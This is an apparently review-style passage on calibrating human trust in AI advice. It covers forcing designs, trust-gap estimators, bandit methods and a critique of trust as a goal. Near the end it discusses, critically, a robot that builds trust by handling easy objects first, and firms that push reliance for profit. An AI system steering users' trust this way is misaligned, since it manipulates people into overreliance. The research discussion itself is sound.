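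These results provide little evidence about whether disclosure would change what people do, because participants made no decisions that the AI could influence. Ventura and colleagues also compared ratings with performance over a whole set of cases, not case by case, so their measure of calibration cannot detect poor resolution. A warning about blurred photographs should lower trust in the AI's judgments of blurred photographs in particular, and a trial could test this by including some.

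Practising on deliberate errors goes further than reading about failures, because users experience them. There is good reason to expect this to work, since drivers in the cruise-control study that Walker and colleagues describe forgot limitations from the manual that they never encountered on the road. But direct evidence on training with planted errors is scarce, and the nearest results are discouraging. In the skin-lesion study, people who saw uncertain predictions beforehand were no better calibrated than people who saw confident ones. In the Georgia Tech evacuation, volunteers still followed a robot minutes after it had made an obvious navigation error. However, neither experiment gave people practice in catching errors with feedback on how they did, which is probably the most important part of training.

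Planted errors could also make users trust the system too little. If 2 of 10 practice cases are wrong but the system errs once in 100 cases at work, a user who takes the practice rate at face value will overestimate its error rate by 19 percentage points. Trainers could avoid this by stating the real error rate and using the practice cases only to show what errors look like. To find out whether the training helped, they would need to compare trained and untrained users some weeks later, on both correct and incorrect outputs.

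### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see a system's advice before answering may look for reasons to agree with it. Designers can prevent this by withholding the advice until users have given their own answer. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

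The best-known evidence for forcing designs comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In an experiment with 199 people, three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with two ordinary displays of explained advice. More recently, the *Nature Medicine* study supported the idea that order matters. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially when it came with explanations.

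Other trials had less favourable results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Making their own judgement before seeing the AI's also did not help the physicians who used the failing heart-sound AI. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles, all participants answered before seeing the advice, yet confident wrong advice still led them to change about a third of correct answers to wrong ones.

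Part of the explanation may be that forcing works only on people who are willing to make the effort. Buçinca and colleagues found that it helped people more if they had a high need for cognition (a motivation to think hard), and the psychiatric designs failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the designs that reduce overreliance most frustrating or cumbersome. The people who most need such a feature may therefore be the first to switch it off.

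Committing to an answer can also make people stick to it. In the three-stage experiment by Cohen and colleagues, among students whose first answer differed from the AI's, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 82 percent of the time, while those most confident switched 36 percent of the time. Sticking to an answer helps if confident students are usually right. But when the AI is much better than its users, as it was on these puzzles, committing to a first answer can also lead them to keep a wrong one.

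Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether other remedies help further once people have judged for themselves (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*). They asked 400 people to answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the number of objects in two photographed jars, such as one holding 856 jellybeans. Everyone answered alone, received advice from the language model GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, some with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some saw the reasoning without a stated answer.

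These remedies reduced overreliance, but generally by reducing all reliance, so people also lost the benefit of good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. Withholding the stated answer made people better at keeping their own correct answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they chose well. Bo and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between overreliance and underreliance may be hard to avoid, and that designers should decide which error matters more for the task. A hospital using a system to screen for a dangerous disease, for example, might accept that doctors would ignore some good advice if they also caught more of the cases the system missed.

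## Systems that estimate a user's trust and respond to it

A disclaimer that makes everyone warier helps people who trust a system too much and harms people who trust it too little. Some researchers therefore want systems to estimate each user's trust during the work and to step in only when it departs from what the system deserves. Such a system repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the user's trust from choices, ratings or sensor readings.
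2. Estimate how much trust the system deserves on the task at hand.
3. Subtract the second estimate from the first to get the trust gap.
4. If the gap passes a threshold, intervene, for example with a warning for overtrust or encouragement for undertrust.
5. Update both estimates after the user's next action and start again.

This loop can record a mistake as a success. If the program encourages a user who already trusts the system enough, the user will probably rely on it more. The estimated gap then shrinks, and the log shows that undertrust was corrected.

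### Inferring overtrust from a choice

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, built a loop that uses behaviour alone. They work with three probabilities: the system's chance of doing a task correctly (its reliability), the user's chance of doing it correctly by hand (the user's capability), and the user's own estimate of the system's reliability, which they treat as trust. A user overtrusts the system if

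trust > capability and capability > reliability,

and undertrusts it if both inequalities run the other way. Someone who hands over a task presumably expects the system to do it better, so the choice itself reveals the first inequality. The program has to estimate only the second, from what its designers know about the system, the task and the conditions.

This rule detects poor choices, which are only loosely related to errors in trust. Suppose a system is right 60 percent of the time, its user would be right 50 percent of the time alone, and the user believes the system is right 95 percent of the time. The user overtrusts the system by 35 percentage points, but using it is still the better choice, so the program does nothing. Now suppose the system is right 50 percent of the time and the user knows this. The user would be right 79 percent of the time alone but expects to be right only 40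 percent of the time. They will use the system, and the program will report overtrust, although their trust is accurate and their self-confidence is too low.

In the experiment, 70 people recruited online flew a simulated drone past 24 checkpoints on a road. At each checkpoint, they either looked for potholes themselves or relied on the drone's automatic inspection. Automatic inspection was 88 percent reliable in good weather and 50 percent reliable in a thunderstorm, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. Participants never learned the correct answers. In a pretest with 32 other people, manual inspection was right 83 percent of the time in good weather and 79 percent in the storm, so automatic inspection was slightly better in good weather and much worse in the storm.

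The weather changed after every eight checkpoints. Some participants in each sequence also received a cue, the message "This choice might not be a good idea." It appeared right after a participant chose the worse option, provided they had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The table gives the share of checkpoints that participants inspected by hand:

| Weather sequence | Cue | First period | Second period | Third period |
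|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cue corrected both overtrust and undertrust, but the evidence is modest for overtrust and weak for undertrust. When the weather first changed, behaviour changed significantly in both sequences among participants with the cue and did not change significantly among those without it. That does not establish that the two groups differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between 50 and 28 percent in the storm. In the other sequence, manual inspection fell by 23 points with the cue and 14 points without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p of about 0.5).

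Even with the cue, participants left half of the checkpoints in that storm to automatic inspection, which was little better than guessing. They told potholes from clean road somewhat better than the group without the cue did (a sensitivity score of 1.29 against 1.02, where zero means guessing). In the other sequence, participants switched to manual inspection in the second storm even without the cue, and by then the two groups' scores were nearly equal. The cue may mainly have helped people learn sooner what they would have learned from experience.

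Okamura and Yamada think the cue broke the kind of self-reinforcing pattern that Lee and See describe, in which people get little new evidence until they change what they do. A simpler explanation is that participants may have complied with the message, which in effect told them which button was wrong, without changing their opinion of the drone. Nobody asked them for that opinion. No group saw the message at fixed or random times either, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of the message itself.

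Putting the cue into words seems to matter a good deal. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), a companion study of overtrust only, compared four cues in a similar task. In the storm, participants who saw a written message inspected 63 percent of checkpoints by hand, compared with 37 to 42 percent for those who got a warning triangle, a falling tone or a drone with cartoon eyes, and 22 percent for those who got no cue. Only the written message led to significantly more inspection than no cue. Accuracy was 72 percent with the message and 60 percent without a cue, but it did not differ significantly across the five groups. The analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants, because the rest steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

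People also hand over tasks to save time or effort. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the user's capability by a factor for how much they want to do the task by hand. With the pretest's figures for the storm, any factor below about 0.63 would make automatic inspection a reasonable choice. The program would then need information about each user's priorities as well as their ability.

### A chatbot that calculates the size of the gap

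A choice reveals only the direction of a gap. The CRiDiT prototype by Ding and colleagues also calculates its size. Fifteen participants used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. Unknown to them, an observer sometimes altered their prompts to produce a flawed, corrected or better-explained answer. One participant without legal training had this session:

| Step | Event | Estimated trust | Estimated deserved trust | Gap |
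|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the session | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Observer introduces a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | Participant's responses raise the trust estimate | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Observer introduces a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant reacts to the flaw | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Observer has the answer corrected | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
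| 10 | Participant has read an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

The threshold for legal tasks was 0.06, so the program classified this participant as undertrusting at the start, overtrusting from step 4 and calibrated at the end. These classifications depend heavily on where the numbers came from.

The opening figure of 0.925 is the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and 0.658 comes from a questionnaire that the participant answered beforehand. The first gap therefore compares an attitude with a benchmark score that has little to do with the legal task. If the system's performance on that task had warranted a figure from about 0.60 to 0.72, the participant would have counted as calibrated. The same kind of comparison put all 15 sessions in undertrust at the start. The program's standard message for undertrust is that the system performs well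 and users can rely on it, and here users would have received it before seeing any answers.

The gap of +0.146 at step 4 depends on the flaw at step 3. If the estimate of deserved trust had still been 0.925, trust of 0.876 would have given a gap of −0.049, within the threshold. The observer chose the flaw and judged its severity, so whether the participant counted as overtrusting depended on one person's judgement. Ding and colleagues describe the rise to 0.876 as self-reported, but the formula gives the participant's decision to accept or reject an answer more than five times the weight of the ratings, so the estimate mostly measures reliance. Participants could also see both estimates on the screen, which may have influenced how they rated the next answer.

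The gap is largest at step 5 because the program updates its two estimates at different times. It lowers its estimate of deserved trust when the observer records a flaw, but updates its estimate of the participant's trust only after the participant has read the answer. A program that reacted to the gap immediately would warn people about overtrusting an answer they had not yet seen.

Across all sessions, 72 percent of steps triggered an intervention. Ding and colleagues had set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, where they judged the risk highest, but those tasks triggered interventions least often (64 percent of steps) because their gaps were smaller. Standard warnings alone left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. Explanations that added information raised the estimate on three of four overtrust steps, when it needed to fall.

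Corrections narrowed the gap on all six overtrust steps where the observer used them. Correcting an answer is a sensible response to overtrust because it improves what the user is about to rely on. But the formula raises deserved trust whenever the observer records a correction, so this result largely follows from the formula itself. Ding and colleagues propose that the next version keep the evidence behind each estimate, so that it can identify which estimate is responsible for a gap. They also propose leaving the classification undefined until the program has evidence about the current task.

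### Estimating trust together with workload and risk

Other systems combine several kinds of evidence about trust. An early example is OPTIMo (Xu and Dudek, 2015), which estimates the trust of people supervising a flying robot. According to *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), OPTIMo uses the robot's performance, the operator's interventions and the operator's own trust ratings. It builds a separate model for each operator and updates the probability of each level of trust as this history grows. The ratings help to interpret the interventions. However, trust is the only mental state in the model, so if an operator takes over for another reason, such as boredom, OPTIMo may lower its estimate of trust.

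Newer models address this by estimating several states at once. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, follow a driver's trust, perceived risk and workload. Each changes from second to second by an equation of the same form. For trust T at second k it is

T(k+1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c,

where d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constant a determines how much trust carries over, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a steady drift. The model assumes that drivers use the automation if their trust is above a personal threshold, their perceived risk is below another, or their workload is above a third. Nine constants and three thresholds make 12 numbers per driver. Under this rule, an overloaded driver may use automation that they hardly trust.

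Sixteen people drove in a simulator, switched the automation on and off as they liked, and rated all three states at some of the intersections. For 13 of them, the model reproduced whether the automation was on or off with at least 80 percent accuracy, but for three of those 13 it predicted that nothing would change. In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of the drive for the seven drivers it described best, then predicted the second half. Accuracy was above 80 percent for four drivers but only 36 and 41 percent for two others.

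Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that a car could use these estimates to decide how early to ask a driver to take over. A driver with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 would get more notice than one with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. That is reasonable if the first driver is paying less attention. However, the simulated car never made a mistake, so high trust in it was not overtrust. A driver's threshold is the level of trust at which they start using the automation, which can be far from the level it deserves.

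The 2026 method produces a range instead of a single value. Each second, the program works out which combinations of trust, risk and workload the driver could have reached, and discards those inconsistent with whether the automation is on. Occasional ratings narrow the range further. If no combination is left, the model must be wrong about that driver, and the program refits it at the next rating. For 11 of the 20 drivers in a simulator study, the ranges agreed with at least 75 percent of later ratings. Some ranges were too wide for agreement to mean much. For one driver with perfect agreement, they covered an average of 38 percent of all possible combinations.

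The method also predicted whether drivers would be using the automation a minute later, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard probabilistic method scored 0.76. The ranges are probably more useful than the extra accuracy for a system that acts on its estimates. If a driver's trust is estimated at between 0.5 and 0.9 and the appropriate level is 0.7, the driver could trust the car too little or too much by up to 0.2, so the program should ask or wait. Jeevanandam and Jain cite several earlier systems that improved performance or safety by responding to people's estimated mental states, but they have not yet connected their estimator to a car that responds.

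### Learning from outcomes whose opinion to follow

Another approach skips the user's attitude altogether. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use a type of algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options, sees how well each choice turns out, and learns which option suits which circumstances. For every case, the algorithm receives the facts of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI. It estimates the best answer, marks each opinion that matches as one to trust, and then learns from the outcome. Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as

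highest possible reward − reward obtained.

They tested the method on recorded decisions about speed dating, the risk that released defendants would break their release terms, and bowel lesions, and report gains in reward of 10 to 38 percent. In the bowel study, 21 endoscopists had diagnosed lesions in 504 videos before and after seeing an AI's opinion. The published rewards imply these accuracies:

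| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 80.3% |
| AI alone | 86.6% |
| Endoscopists with the AI's advice | 84.7% |
| Best of three bandit algorithms | 95.6% |
| Worst of three bandit algorithms | 75.4% |

The best algorithm would have beaten both the doctors and the AI. But a different algorithm came first in each of the three areas, and a hospital that picked the wrong one would have done worse than its doctors alone. The data contain 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 lesions, about 17 per lesion, in shuffled order, so the algorithm may have learned to recognise some lesions from earlier outcomes. That would not help with a new patient.

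The measure of miscalibration also counts reliance on wrong AI advice when the user had no way to tell it was wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and a doctor who knows this follows it in every case because nothing distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. The doctor's trust is calibrated on average, but the formula still counts every error as miscalibration. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that they measure reliance and not people's inner trust.

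Ignoring attitudes is an advantage if the aim is only to make better decisions, but it makes it harder to predict what people will do when the system changes or to know what to explain to them. The method also assumes immediate and accurate feedback, whereas a biopsy result may take days. Henrique and Santos have not yet tested whether people would follow the algorithm's indications. If people did, they would have to decide how much to trust the algorithm as well as the automated adviser it assesses.

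### Wrong alarms and unknown reliability

When overtrust is rare, a detector of it can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose users overtrust a system at 10 percent of moments, and a detector flags 80 percent of those moments and 20 percent of the others. These figures are invented, but the detector's accuracy is comparable to that of the better laboratory sensors. If each flag triggered a warning, only 31 percent of the warnings would go to users who were overtrusting the system. The rest could make well-calibrated users too wary.

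Okamura and Yamada's rule partly addresses this problem by warning a user only when the detector has also flagged at least one of the previous two moments. If the detector's errors were independent and each user's trust stayed the same over the three moments, the rule would raise the share of justified warnings to 54 percent. It would not help against a persistent error, such as a wrong estimate of the user's ability, because the detector would repeat the mistake. Designers can also choose interventions that do little harm when they are wrong. Asking a user to look again at one case takes a few seconds, while telling them that the system is unreliable may affect how they treat many later cases.

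Anyone who can accurately estimate how much trust an automated system deserves may not need to estimate the user's trust. The drone program had the information that people outperformed automatic inspection in a storm, so it could have recommended manual inspection as soon as a storm began or disabled the automatic option. Leaving the choice to users makes more sense if they sometimes have information that the program lacks. Waiting for repeated poor choices before intervening also spares users who already choose well from unnecessary messages.

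How much trust an automated system deserves may be unknown in new conditions. For example, a car's estimate of its own reliability may come from dry roads. If the driver grips the wheel and switches off the automation the first time the car meets snow, the program will treat this as undertrust and encourage the driver to rely on the car, even though their caution is justified. A safer system would withhold encouragement when it lacks evidence about the current conditions, much as Ding and colleagues propose. It would correct undertrust less often, but that is usually less harmful than encouraging too much trust when a mistake could cause a crash.

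### Watching people and steering them

A system that uses bodily signals to estimate trust and respond to it has to record them continuously. Drivers in the 2025 simulator study wore a heart monitor, a skin-conductance sensor, a brain-imaging cap and eye-tracking glasses, although the published model used none of these recordings. Laboratory participants consent to this for an hour, but in a car or an office the same sensors could reveal fatigue, stress or illness to a manufacturer or employer that has other uses for the information.

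Much of this monitoring may be unnecessary. The driving models need only a record of when the automation is on and a few ratings, and the 2026 version can limit its questions to the states that affect a particular driver's behaviour. Designers could also keep the estimates inside the car and delete them after each trip. These measures reduce the privacy problem but do not remove it, because a record of how often an employee defers to a system is also sensitive.

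Influencing trust can also become manipulation. A table-clearing robot built in 2018 removed plastic bottles before reaching for a wine glass, in order to build its partner's trust. This reduced unnecessary interventions by people who started with little trust, and a careful new employee might also start with easy objects. But success with bottles is weak evidence that the robot can handle glasses, and if it often dropped them, the same strategy would lead people to overtrust it.

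Changing a user's trust is easier to defend if the system gives the user relevant evidence, if the method would still work once the user knew its purpose, and if the system lowers trust as readily as it raises it. Okamura and Yamada's cue does well on the third condition because it discouraged both relying on the system too much and relying on it too little. It also left the decision to the user. It does worse on the first condition because its message gave no reason. Companies that profit from heavier use have a motive to correct only undertrust. An outside auditor could check for this by comparing how often a product encourages and discourages reliance with its actual error rates.

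### Whether trust is the right target

A more basic objection is that good decisions often depend on something other than matching trust to reliability. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool's measurement of distance, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about. Waiting, turning back or asking an experienced hiker might all have been better.

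Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration suits "small-world" problems, whose options, possible outcomes and goals are known. Calibration requires someone to know which outputs are correct, a stable standard for judging them, and a fixed set of options. Many real decisions lack these. An AI system may even change what its user wants, and with it the standard the user would judge the system by. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to also help people choose a strategy for making the decision and work out which goals and alternatives matter. Deciding whether to rely on an AI would then be only one of several strategies.

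The Anthropic trial with professional analysts illustrates their point. Its four analytical choices had no correct option, so the analysts could not have used any figure for the agent's reliability to decide whether to follow it. A list of the alternatives and the reasons for each might have helped, if they had seen it before the agent recommended one.

One reply is to give trust calibration a better mathematical basis. Decision theorists have proposed measuring reliance against an ideal user who combines all the available information rationally. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has specified the options and the value of each outcome, which is the hard part of an open-ended decision. They also concede that their own alternative is hard to evaluate, since few people would call the injured hiker's decision a success even if the hiker had reasoned well.

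Benk and Sokol do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Much of the work people hand to automation is well defined, such as detecting a pothole or keeping a car in its lane. Open-ended decisions also contain parts that someone can check, such as the length of a path or the code behind an analysis. Moving AI to a higher level does not remove the question of trust either. A hiker who asks an AI tool to list the options still has to judge whether it has left out an important one, and omissions are harder to count than wrong answers.
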